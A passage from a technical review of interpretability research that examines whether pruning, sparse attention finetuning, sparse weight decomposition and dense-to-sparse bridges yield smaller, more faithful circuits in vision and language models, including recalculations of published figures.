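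IOI is the study's only task on which the two models perform equally well. On the Greater-Than task, the adversarially trained model also had fewer active features (360 against 563), but it scored lower on the task (0.44 against 0.67), so it may have had less to represent. Nobody tried to explain either model's circuits, so we don't know whether a person would find it easier to predict the behavior of the model with fewer features or the one with fewer edges.

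## Pruned vision transformers: fewer connections, the same number of parts

A drop in circuit size supports the fifth premise only if it means that fewer parts do the computation. Gao and colleagues couldn't check this directly because they trained their dense and sparse models separately. Pruning a trained model avoids this problem because it removes only weights and keeps all the nodes. Zhang compared the original and pruned models for a vision transformer, and concluded in the first version of the study, from March 2026, that pruning spreads the computation over more nodes. That conclusion changed in the November 2026 revision, where most of the increase was gone.

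### The same model before and after pruning

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Zhang's main model, DeiT-III B/16, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Zhang pruned it with Wanda, which scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of its input, then sets the lowest-scoring weights for each output of a layer to zero. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 10 therefore scores higher than a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1. Zhang then finetuned the model for two epochs to regain lost accuracy. Accuracy was 83.7 percent before pruning, 80.4 percent with 70 percent of the weights removed, and 61.5 percent with 90 percent removed.

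For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched for a circuit that tells images of that class from other images. The search closely follows Gao and colleagues' method, with learned on–off masks, mean ablation and a penalty on the number of active nodes. The model has 74,160 nodes. Most are single neurons or channels, but each attention head has only three nodes, one each for its query, key and value.

The table gives the averages from the March version. The second edge column and the last column are recalculations from its figures.

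| Weights removed | Nodes in circuit | Edges in circuit | Edges, share of survivors | Published quality score | Score using nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.03% | 32.42% | 32.4% | 0.602 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 36.43% | 34.23% | 38.0% | 0.607 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 36.42% | 26.89% | 38.4% | 0.675 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 37.83% | 19.90% | 39.8% | 0.727 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 41.60% | 12.94% | 43.1% | 0.780 | 0.52 |

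At 70 percent sparsity, the circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges than the dense model's but about 9,300 more nodes. According to Zhang, pruning reduces what each neuron can do, so the model has to spread the work across more neurons, which this reference calls redistribution.

### A quality score that changes with the unit

The March version also combines accuracy and size in one number, the normalized circuit quality:

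(circuit accuracy / full model accuracy) · (1 − circuit nodes / all nodes)

A higher score is supposed to mean a more accurate and more compact circuit. The published scores rise steadily with sparsity, which is odd because the share of nodes also rises and the formula penalizes nodes.

The scores instead match accuracy multiplied by one minus the share of edges. For the dense circuits, 0.8912 · (1 − 0.3242) is 0.602, and at 70 percent sparsity, 0.8964 · (1 − 0.1294) is 0.780. The other three scores fit the same calculation. It also omits the division by the full model's accuracy, unless the published accuracies already include it.

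With node shares, as the formula specifies, the dense model scores 0.8912 · (1 − 0.2903), or 0.63, and the 70 percent model scores 0.8964 · (1 − 0.4160), or 0.52. This reverses the published ranking, and the dense model scores highest. Dividing by the full models' accuracies would restore the published order only if the pruned model were at least 17 percent less accurate than the dense one, but it was about 4 percent less accurate on the 1,000 classes.

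### Fewer edges than what?

The fall in edges also depends on which total they are measured against. The March version gives circuit size as a percentage of "total edges", which could mean the dense model's edges or only those that survived pruning. It probably means the dense model's. As sparsity rose from 10 to 30 percent, the share of surviving weights fell from 90 to 70 percent, or to 0.78 times its earlier value. The circuit's edge share fell by almost the same proportion, to 0.79 times its earlier value, while its node share stayed the same. If the total had been the surviving edges, the edge share should hardly have changed.

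The circuits at 70 percent sparsity therefore contain 43 percent of the surviving edges, whereas the dense circuits contain 32 percent. As in the toy layer described earlier, the baseline for the drop in edges is the effect of pruning on a fixed set of nodes. Random pruning would have left the dense circuits with 0.3 · 32.42, or 9.7 percent of the original edges. The pruned model's circuits have 12.94 percent, so the number of edges fell by less than pruning alone would explain, and these figures give no evidence of concentration.

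### Why the nodes increased so early

More than half of the rise in nodes, 7.4 of 12.6 points, had already appeared at 10 percent sparsity, when Wanda had removed only the lowest-scoring weights. Between 10 and 50 percent, the share rose by just 1.4 points. This pattern doesn't fit redistribution, because if lost weights forced a model to spread its work, the effect should grow as more weights are removed.

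Something other than pruning probably caused the difference between the dense model and all the pruned ones. Recovery finetuning is an obvious candidate, because only the pruned models received it. Finetuning certainly changed the model. Accuracy had already fallen to 81.5 percent at 10 percent sparsity and then barely changed up to 50 percent sparsity, and a dense model that Zhang later finetuned without pruning scored 81.6 percent.

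The other possible cause is the search, because the March version penalized circuit size twice as strongly for the dense model as for the pruned ones. Zhang weakened the penalty for the pruned models because the stronger setting lowered the 70 percent model's circuit accuracy from 89.6 to 83.0 percent.

The November version provides evidence on both. Finetuning the dense model without pruning enlarged its circuits by only 0.24 percentage points, while halving the penalty doubled them, from 7.5 to 15.1 percent of the nodes. The unequal penalty is therefore the more likely cause of most of the early jump, though this isn't certain because the two versions search differently. In the March search, the 70 percent model still needed 40 percent of its nodes under the stronger penalty, and that share varied between 33 and 46 percent across five penalties with no steady trend. This variation makes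 the March search a poor basis for explaining differences of a few percentage points.

### A stricter comparison

The November version uses the same penalty for every model and adds the finetuned dense model as a control. It also changes what a circuit has to do and how Zhang compares sizes.

Circuits now have to reproduce the model's own decision about whether an image belongs to the class, rather than the correct label. Zhang showed why this matters with a test much like Drori's nonsense task. The search had to find a circuit in the dense model that gave one class's answer to images of an unrelated class, such as "zebra" for pictures of pizza. It found circuits that did this with 92.9 percent accuracy on new images, using 19 percent of the nodes. With random labels, which follow no rule, accuracy was 52.5 percent, so the search was building a rule that the model doesn't follow rather than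 merely memorizing images.

A second change limits the amplification that normalization causes when most nodes are off. Freezing each divisor at the full model's value made some calculations overflow, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang instead divides by the larger of the full model's value and the circuit's own. This prevents amplification without the overflow, but the circuits can't run without values from the full model.

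The third change is matched fidelity, measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement between circuit and model, and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 images. If each labels 50 images "zebra", they would agree on 50 by chance, and κ is 0.8. If each labels only 20 "zebra", they would agree on 68 by chance, and κ is 0.69. Heavily pruned models recognise their classes less often, so raw agreement overstates how well their circuits match them. For each class, Zhang finds the highest κ that all the models' circuits can reach, then trims each circuit to the smallest size that reaches it. The average target is 0.69.

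The order of the training images also affected the result. When the search processed all images of the class before any others, the circuits of one 90 percent sparse model were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. With shuffled images, the difference was 1.5 points on the same 20 classes. The November version therefore uses one fixed shuffled order.

### Slightly more nodes, and no less sharing

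Under this protocol, the dense model's circuits contain 15.0 percent of its nodes. Its shared core, the nodes that appear in at least 90 percent of the class circuits, makes up 2.66 percent. The next table shows how four pruned models differ from the dense model. After pruning, two were retrained on the correct labels and two by distillation, which trains the pruned model to match the original's outputs.

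| Weights removed | Recovery | Circuit size, points above dense | Shared core, points above dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | distillation | +0.57 | +0.16 |
| 70% | labels | +0.75 | +0.24 |
| 90% | distillation | +0.84 | +0.45 |
| 90% | labels | +0.72 | +0.44 |

The largest difference here is 0.84 points, or about 620 nodes on top of 11,100, compared with 12.6 points in the March version. All four size differences are statistically reliable but small. Finetuning accounts for some of the increase. Compared directly with the finetuned dense model, the model with 70 percent of its weights removed and recovery training on labels needed 0.58 points more.

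Pruning also did not disentangle the circuits for different classes. The core made up at least as large a share of each circuit as before. Circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of bird, overlap slightly more than circuits for unrelated ones, and pruning barely changed that difference.

The result is similar when counting weights. The dense circuits contain 22.8 percent of the dense model's weights, and the pruned circuits contain 23.7 to 24.8 percent of the weights that survive pruning. At 70 percent sparsity, a pruned circuit therefore has roughly 31 to 33 percent as many weights as its dense counterpart. Random pruning would leave a fixed set of nodes with 30 percent of its weights, so almost all of the reduction in edges is what pruning would do to any set of nodes that size.

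The difference in node count is small, but its direction is less certain. Without the limit on normalization, the distilled models' circuits are smaller than the dense model's by 0.2 points at 70 percent sparsity and 2.3 points at 90 percent, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. When the replacement activations come from images of another class instead of averages, there is an increase of 1.09 points at 70 percent sparsity and almost none at 90 percent. No version of the test shows a reliable decrease. The absolute figure of 15 percent is also an artefact of the procedure, since a stronger penalty yields dense circuits with about half as many nodes at the same κ. The evidence supports "about the same number of nodes" better than "more nodes".

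### Whether the nodes became clearer

A circuit with the same number of nodes could still be easier to understand if each node had a clearer role. Zhang measured how well the activation of an important neuron separates one class from the rest, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. In the last block, the average was 0.853 in the dense model, 0.773 in the finetuned dense model, and 0.791 in the model that had 70 percent of its weights removed and was then recovered on labels. Finetuning alone lowered the measure, and adding pruning raised it slightly. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered it further.

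The sparse autoencoder results in the March version need the same correction. An autoencoder explained 99.25 percent of the variation in the dense model's last-block activations, but only 94.06 percent in the model pruned to 70 percent sparsity. Zhang took this drop as a sign that representations had become more distributed. But the figure for the finetuned dense model was 96.14 percent, so finetuning alone accounts for about 60 percent of the drop.

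Zhang also checked whether the classes whose circuits shrank most were the ones whose neurons became clearest. Across the 100 classes, changes in circuit size had little or no relation to changes in the neuron measures, the autoencoder features or the quality of heat maps that mark important pixels. No correlation exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Class selectivity is a narrow measure of what a neuron means, though, and nobody tried to explain these circuits by hand.

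### Restoring the missing weights

If pruning only removes connections among a circuit's original nodes, restoring those connections should repair the damage. Zhang tested this in four steps.

1. Find a class's circuit in the dense model.
2. Remove 70 percent of the dense model's weights at once, without finetuning, and measure how much the log-probability of the correct class falls.
3. Restore a sample of the pruned weights that connect two nodes in the circuit, at their original values. On average this is about 3.6 percent of the weights in the model's blocks.
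4. Repeat with as many weights from elsewhere and compare the repairs.

With Wanda pruning, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93 percent of the damage and raised average accuracy on the class from 70 to 84 percent. Restoring weights in random sets of nodes undid at most 22 percent. Restoring them in other classes' circuits undid at most 42 percent, which is plausible given that the circuits share nodes. A stricter test compared equal numbers of weights with similar pruning scores inside and outside the circuit. Restoring those inside undid 94 percent of the damage, compared with 8 percent for those outside, and restoring the circuit's weights undid more damage in all 100 classes.

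The circuit also beat simpler ways of choosing weights for the class. Ranking weights by Wanda scores calculated only on that class's images undid 65 percent of the damage. This comparison is a better reason to trust the circuits than their accuracy under ablation, because most of the network keeps running during this test. If a circuit worked only through amplification or cancelling deletions, there would be no obvious reason for it to include the weights that matter when most of the network is running.

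The results fit thinning well, but they describe the model immediately after pruning, when some weights have been set to zero and the rest are unchanged. Other nodes could still learn to take over during recovery finetuning, which the restoration test doesn't cover.

### Fragile models need larger circuits

The small increase in nodes could also come from the way researchers extract circuits. A circuit with 15 percent of the nodes has to work while the other 85 percent are ablated. If a pruned model tolerates ablation less well, its circuits must keep more nodes to reach the same κ, even if the intact pruned model doesn't spread its computation over more nodes than the unpruned model does.

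Zhang measured this tolerance by replacing a random 10 percent of all nodes with their average values. The pruned models lost more accuracy than the dense one, and the 90 percent sparse models kept almost none, as one would expect if the dense model has spare connections that compensate for lost nodes and pruning removes them.

Fragility doesn't fully explain the increase in circuit size. At 70 percent sparsity, Wanda and magnitude pruning (which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values) left models equally fragile, but their circuits were 0.82 and 2.12 points larger than the dense model's, respectively. Fragility better explains the increase at 90 percent sparsity, because it almost vanished when Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages.

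### Thinning or redistribution?

Concentration is the easiest of the three explanations to reject, because neither the number of nodes nor the circuit's share of the surviving weights fell. Three findings support thinning: the number of edges fell about as much as expected from pruning, the number of nodes barely changed, and restoring the original circuit's connections repaired most of the damage.

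Zhang separately tested whether class information spreads to more neurons after pruning, by training simple classifiers on the most informative neurons in a block and measuring how many they needed to recognise a class. In the early blocks, classifiers using eight neurons scored about the same at 70 percent sparsity as in the finetuned dense model (0.880 against 0.884, where 0.5 is chance), and scores in later blocks hardly changed. This is evidence against spreading, though a classifier can find information in neurons that the model itself doesn't use.

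At 90 percent sparsity, there are more signs of redistribution. The eight-neuron classifiers fell to 0.857 in the early blocks. The circuits grew by some 600 nodes overall, with about 540 to 560 more MLP neurons but about 150 to 190 fewer nodes at the outputs of the normalization layers. These models had also lost more than a fifth of their accuracy, so they may simply be using a worse method to solve the task.

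The number of nodes can't show whether pruning thinned a circuit or redistributed it, because both can produce the same number. Suppose the dense model uses nodes 1 to 100 for a class. If the pruned model uses the same 100 nodes with fewer connections, pruning has thinned the circuit. If it uses nodes 51 to 150, the circuit still has 100 nodes, but pruning has redistributed half of the computation to different nodes.

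Telling these apart requires comparing the nodes themselves, which Zhang decided against because the search isn't repeatable enough. Two searches on the same model found circuits of about the same size with an overlap of 0.65 (shared nodes divided by all the nodes in either circuit). Two random sets, each containing 15 percent of the nodes, would have an overlap of only about 0.08, so one could still check whether dense and pruned circuits overlap less than circuits from repeated searches on the same model.

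Even if dense and pruned circuits overlapped by 0.65, a pruned and finetuned model could keep the same nodes and use the connections between them differently. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that networks can share units without sharing the weights that do the computing, and they compare units to wires that only transmit information.

These results come from two vision transformers, both trained on labelled images and pruned afterwards. The DeiT-B circuits cover only 20 classes. They were larger on average after pruning, but only two of the four main differences were statistically reliable. Models that learn without labels may organise their features differently. Models that are sparse during training may also differ, because training can fit their computation to the few connections available, whereas a pruned model inherits an arrangement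 that developed with all its weights. Drori's sparse-trained language models had circuits with fewer nodes, so the vision results don't contradict the findings of Gao and colleagues.

### Clusters of weights and division of labour

Pruning could also make a network easier to study by dividing it into groups of units that researchers can examine separately. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural modularity, in which units have many connections within groups and few between them, from functional modularity, in which the groups do different jobs. Structural modularity is a property of the weights, so researchers can measure it without knowing what the network does.

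Pruned weights tend to form cleaner clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) pruned networks to 90 percent sparsity, divided each into four clusters, and compared the result with 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. The pruned networks often clustered better than every shuffled copy, though the paper calls them "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

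Zhang found the same tendency in DeiT-III using the normalized cut. This measure adds up the share of each cluster's total connection weight that leaves the cluster, so a lower value means cleaner clusters. The dense model's value was 0.27 below that of shuffled copies, and the gap grew to 0.54 at 70 percent sparsity and 1.03 at 90 percent. Much of this growth came from where the zeros were, since the gaps were only 0.33 and 0.48 when the shuffled copies kept the same zeros. Although the clusters became cleaner, the circuits for different classes were no more separate than before.

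Béna and Goodman show how weak the link can be even in a network built to have two modules. Each module received an image of one digit. To solve the task, it had to recognise its own digit and learn only whether the other was odd or even, so one bit of communication was enough. The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed, and measured structural modularity as

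*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

*Q* reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections between the modules. At *Q* = 0.4, only one in nine of the possible connections between them remains. Even above that level, the modules were only weakly specialized until *Q* neared its maximum, where specialization rose sharply. Specialization also depended on the modules being small and the two digits being largely independent, since there is less reason for a module to specialize in one digit when the other can be predicted from it.

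Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) also tried to create useful modules, by training for clusters directly. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, they added a penalty on connections between clusters. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained without the penalty had circuits with 61 percent more parameters on average than those trained with it. Thinning can't explain the difference, because the penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters. Under the fifth premise, the smaller circuits should reflect a simpler organisation.

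The clusters did not specialize as the researchers had hoped. Training the language model Gemma for modularity on chemistry questions produced no specialization by topic and worsened its performance. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, the researchers said the method produced networks that were easier to interpret. In the July revision, which had a new title, they reported smaller circuits but concluded that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

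Functional specialization can also exist without visible clusters. Csordás and colleagues froze trained networks and learned masks over individual weights to find those needed for a particular task. In ordinary image classifiers, they found weights that mattered mainly for one class, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy on that class. They also trained a network to add two pairs of numbers, and it learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. Removing the weights for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100 to 20 percent but left accuracy on the second at 94 percent. Each set of weights had a distinct job, but a network that reused one adder would have been simpler to describe.

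*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports more success from rewarding specialization itself. One training objective concentrates each input's activity in a few groups of neurons, and another encourages different inputs to use different groups. The groups' activity came to correlate with image classes, with almost no loss of accuracy. Enforcing clusters in the weights, by contrast, reduced accuracy and did not give the groups meaningful roles. Dense networks trained with the same two objectives also developed specialized groups, so the specialization didn't depend on having few connections.

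## Making existing language models sparser: how the computation changes

Pruning removed connections from the circuits in Zhang's vision transformers but left the number of nodes about the same. Researchers have tried three other ways to make a trained language model sparser, all meant to produce smaller circuits. Those circuits explain the trained model only if they still describe its computation. An ordinary circuit search isolates parts that the model already has. Finetuning for sparsity can reorganize the computation, so the model reaches the same answers by different steps. Rewriting the weights can re-express the computation, keeping the steps but dividing them into different parts.

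### Closing attention edges

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) finetune a trained model until its attention heads read from far fewer tokens, while the weights stay dense. An edge here is one token reading from one earlier token through one head, so the paper's edge counts aren't comparable with counts of weights or of connections between components.

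In an ordinary head, a softmax function turns the matches between queries and keys into positive weights that add up to 1. A weight can be tiny but never exactly zero. Draye and colleagues multiply each weight by a gate that is either 1 or 0. The gate between tokens *i* and *j* is open with probability

σ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ)

where *q*ᵢ is the query, *k*ⱼ is the key and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the product is 3, the gate is open 95 percent of the time. If it is −6, the gate is open 0.25 percent of the time. A head can also close all its gates and pass on nothing, which softmax alone doesn't allow.

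Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open edges. Training minimises that number on the condition that the next-token loss *L* stays at or below a target τ. In practice, it minimises

(expected open edges) + λ(*L* − τ)

and adjusts λ along the way. While the loss is above the target, λ rises and training works mainly on predictions. Once the loss is below the target, λ falls and training closes more gates. An additional term keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

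| Model | Time on one H100 | Loss before | Loss after | Attention edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7 days | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 14 days | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

On a 64-token text, the length used to train GPT-2, the average head now has fewer than ten of its 2,080 possible edges open.

These percentages make the change look larger than it is, because every edge in a dense model counts as active, however small its weight. Many dense heads also put much of their attention on the first token, probably because softmax requires attention weights to sum to one. In GPT-2, the share going to that token stays high through the later layers, while in the sparse version it drops to roughly zero by the middle of the model.

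### Smaller circuits, partly in different heads

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues score each head or attention edge by replacing its activation with the one from a contrasting prompt. They keep the top-ranked ones, ablate the rest, and count how many the model needs to retain 90 percent of its preference for the right answer. This fidelity target is the same for both models, but the ablation method may differ, because they try zero and mean ablation on each model and report whichever gives the smaller circuit.

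On a task that involves copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61 of its 144. On the other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges than the originals. Those tasks were IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2, and a longer version of IOI and a Python docstring task in OLMo.

The drop in heads is better evidence of concentration than the drop in edges. GPT-2 lost about 450 times as many edges as it kept, and OLMo about 230 times as many, so even the largest reduction in a circuit was smaller than the reduction in the whole model. The figure of 61 heads may also be too high. Ranking heads by replacing them one at a time gives low scores to heads that back each other up, as in the toy graph earlier, so reaching 90 percent can take a long list of heads.

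The smaller circuits look easier to follow. In the copying circuit, each token attends to a single earlier position at a fixed distance. Draye and colleagues also traced how the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads carried 80 percent of the effect of "large" on the answer, and all five read from that word and wrote directly to the last position. The original model needed more than forty heads to account for the same share.

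The sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 shared about 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads for IOI and Greater-Than. Their individual attention edges overlapped less. The open edges of each sparse head had a 5 to 10 percent overlap with an equal number of the highest-weighted edges in the corresponding dense head, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads.

Neither figure measures precisely how much changed. Two random sets of *k* heads out of 144 would share *k*/144 of their members on average, which is 7 percent for ten heads but 42 percent for sixty. The overlap in heads therefore shows continuity only if *k* is small. The edge figure may exaggerate the change, because the highest-weighted edges of many dense heads lead to the first token, and finetuning removes most of those. The comparison also lacks a control like Zhang's, a dense model finetuned for equally long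 without the sparsity penalty. GPT-2 trained for another 1.2 million steps, which could move functions from one head to another even without the penalty.

Draye and colleagues say their goal is "not to preserve the computational circuit" of the dense model, which they consider too spread out to interpret. They say finetuning should reorganize it into simpler pathways, so they don't see the difference as a failure. In this reference's terms, the result is concentration, probably with some redistribution.

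The smaller circuit therefore explains the finetuned model. At most about half of its most important IOI heads are also among the most important in the original GPT-2. For anyone trying to explain the original model, this change in computation is a bigger problem than having to finetune, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists as the main limitation of this approach.

This problem goes away if people use the sparse model in place of the original. That is more realistic with this method than with weight-sparse training from scratch, because the gates add little computation. The sparse OLMo scored about as well as the original on a range of benchmarks. In a preliminary test using a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context window of 8,192 tokens, the sparse model found a sentence hidden in a long text 91.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for a dense model finetuned on the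 same data.

### Writing one matrix as two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, try to rewrite a trained model's computation in a sparser form without changing it. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) replaces a weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*. An input vector *h* passes through *A* to give one number per intermediate unit, and these numbers then pass through *B*. Each unit reads only the input coordinates where its column of *A* is nonzero, and writes only to the output coordinates where its row of *B* is nonzero. For example, if ten inputs all feed the same ten outputs with equal weights, *W* needs 100 entries to represent the connections, but one unit can represent them with ten read edges and ten write edges.

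The method minimises the average of

‖*hW* − *hAB*‖²

while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in *A* and *B* to *K*. The average runs over activations recorded while the model reads ordinary text. The sparsity *s* is 1 − *K*/*N*, where *N* is the number of nonzero entries in *W*. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so an algorithm alternates between the two matrices, refitting one while it holds the other fixed and keeping only the largest entries.

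Because the average uses real activations, *AB* can differ a lot from *W* in directions that the model rarely uses. At *s* = 0.75, on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, the size of *W* − *AB* was 41.5 percent of the size of *W*. A version fitted directly to the weights reduced this to 36.6 percent but preserved the model's predictions less well at high sparsity. SWD therefore approximates what the matrix does on typical text, and the match could be worse on unusual text.

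Yan and colleagues compared SWD with transcoders and with a variant of Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition. Each method replaced the same matrix, the output half of the MLP block in layer 8 of GPT-2 small (counting layers from zero). The main comparison included only replacements whose effects on the model's loss differed by no more than 0.001. SWD reached that level with 16,384 tokens of text, while the transcoders used about 2 million.

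They then ranked each method's units by a gradient score, kept the top *k* and mean-ablated the others. They measured sufficiency as the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remained after pruning, relative to the same replacement before pruning. They measured necessity as the fall in that preference. A circuit's edges are the nonzero read and write weights of its units.

On IOI, Greater-Than, a docstring task and a pronoun task, SWD at *s* = 0.5 reached the same sufficiency and necessity with fewer edges than the other methods. The widest gap with exact figures is on Greater-Than under zero ablation, where SWD at a sparser setting, *s* = 0.75, retained the full preference with 12,303 edges and a transcoder needed 184,320. The two replacements differ in fidelity, since SWD raised the model's loss by 0.0083 and the transcoder by only 0.0005.

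The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so each transcoder unit has 3,840 edges and the transcoder's circuit has 48 units. An average SWD unit at this sparsity has 768 edges, so the SWD circuit probably has about 16 units. The SWD circuit is therefore smaller because it has roughly a third as many units and roughly a fifth as many edges per unit.

Each of these circuits covers only one matrix, while all the attention heads and the other eleven MLP blocks run as usual, so none is a complete circuit for its task. High sufficiency can mean only that the task hardly depends on that matrix. For instance, one version of SWD kept 96.2 percent of the preference on the docstring task with three units. The comparison had the same result in larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B, again with a single matrix replaced. When SWD replaced both matrices of an MLP block in GPT-2, its advantage was less consistent,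 and a transcoder did about as well on several measures.

### Few units with many edges

SWD might need fewer edges just because it splits the matrix into units that researchers can rank and remove one by one. To test this, Yan and colleagues split the same matrix in two other ways that reproduce it exactly but use dense factors. One is the singular value decomposition, which finds the directions a matrix amplifies most. The other picks a random rotation *Q*, then sets *B* to *Q* and *A* to *W* times the inverse of *Q*, so that *AB* equals *W*.

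Both needed more edges than SWD for the same sufficiency and necessity because each of their units connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs. Ten such units have 38,400 edges, as many as 50 average SWD units at *s* = 0.75. Inaccuracy can't explain the difference, since both are accurate to within rounding error.

The results were closer when circuit size was measured in units. The exact factorizations did about as well as SWD on IOI and on parts of the docstring task, even though one of them starts from a random rotation. A circuit with few units can therefore result from dividing up the matrix arbitrarily. Each unit may have thousands of connections, and there may be no reason to expect it to mean anything.

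SWD's units aren't unique either. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units can depend on the objective, the sample of text, the starting point and the sparsity. The units also still read from and write to the original neurons and residual channels, which keep whatever mixture of meanings they had before.

Yan and colleagues had a language model label some of the SWD units ranked highly for Greater-Than, to check whether the units have recognisable meanings. Four of the six units they highlight had labels about numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits a task about years. But the labels come from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and most of the quoted passages are about lobsters. These passages give body lengths in centimetres and the years zoologists named the species, so many units would look numerical on them.

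### Replacing every matrix

Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which left 32 percent as many nonzero weights. The small errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. They then finetuned the nonzero values while keeping the zeros in place, which lowered the loss to 3.44. They also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with almost exactly as many nonzero weights, and its loss was 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text.

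The finetuning makes it less clear whether the units reflect the original GPT-2's computation. It trains the model to predict the next token, with no term for agreement with the original model. The connections still come from the original weights, but their strengths can shift towards any solution that predicts text well.

The finetuned replacement gave usable circuits on all four tasks. In the model trained from scratch, ablating the circuits for IOI and the docstring task barely reduced performance. The comparison favours SWD, because the circuit search in the model trained from scratch could choose only MLP neurons, and IOI depends heavily on attention heads. That model was also far less sparse than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

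### Bridges between two models

Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around the large amount of compute that sparse training requires, one of which is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. To try this, they leave the dense model unchanged and train a weight-sparse model alongside it. A pair of maps called a bridge connects the two models before every attention and MLP block. An encoder converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back.

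The sparse model and the bridges train together on four goals.

- The sparse model should predict the next token.
- Each translation should come close to the other model's actual activations.
- If the dense model runs up to some point and the sparse model takes over from the translated activations, the final prediction should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold when the sparse model goes first and the dense model finishes.

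A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to assign the blocks to the two models. Training covers only the mixtures that switch models once.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether a change to one channel of the sparse model has a matching effect in the dense model. They picked a channel from a pruned circuit and recorded its value on the actual prompt (*a*) and on a contrasting prompt (*a*′). At each token, they added

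*t* · (*a*′ − *a*) · *d*

to the dense model's activations. Here *d* is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, after a correction for scale, and *t* is a strength between 0 and 1.

In the first experiment, the channel recorded whether a string had opened with a single or a double quote. The prompt contained a double-quoted string. When the researchers moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

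The second experiment used a channel that is strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line, and the researchers moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe this result as consistent with a partial edit of the dense model's representation. The dense model may also store this information in places that the channel doesn't correspond to.

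These experiments show that the dense model has a direction that affects the same choice as the sparse channel, and that the bridge can find it. They don't show that the two models compute the quote type or use it afterwards in the same way. A dense model could spread that work over dozens of neurons and heads and still respond to the same edit. Some transfer is also expected, because the fourth goal trains the decoder to produce activations that the dense model can use.

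The training setup provides some further support, because the bridges encourage the two models to match before every block. Models that agree at all eight points have less room to compute the output differently than models that agree only on the output. But the agreement is approximate, and the computations within a block can still differ. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Using a bridged circuit to explain the dense model also depends on how well the circuit matches the sparse model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found that pruned circuits sometimes get their answers by steps that the sparse model doesn't use. In such cases, even a perfect bridge would carry the wrong explanation over to the dense model.

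### Whose computation the circuit explains

| Method | Model in which researchers find the circuit | Connection to the original model | What happens to the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention finetuning | the finetuned model | similar predictions, some of the same heads | reorganized |
| SWD, one matrix | the original with one matrix approximated | similar output from that matrix on ordinary text | re-expressed |
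| SWD, all matrices, finetuned | a sparse model built from the original weights | connections derived from the original weights | re-expressed, then partly retrained |
| Bridges | a separate sparse model | learned translations, two steering experiments | imitated by another model |

SWD with one matrix stays closest to the original model but explains the least, since most of the model remains dense and unexamined. Sparse attention gives the clearest account of how information moves between tokens, but in a different model from the original. Only bridges could in principle explain a complete dense model without altering it. They also require the most compute, because the sparse model needs the same inefficient training as any other weight-sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow and important kind of text, such as examples of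 deception or refusal.

Researchers could test any of these explanations by using the sparse circuit to predict a specific mistake and then checking whether the original model makes it. The bracket-counting predictions don't settle this, because the dense models that failed on long lists weren't bridged to the sparse one. A more convincing test would use a bridged pair and a mistake that nobody would expect without seeing the circuit.
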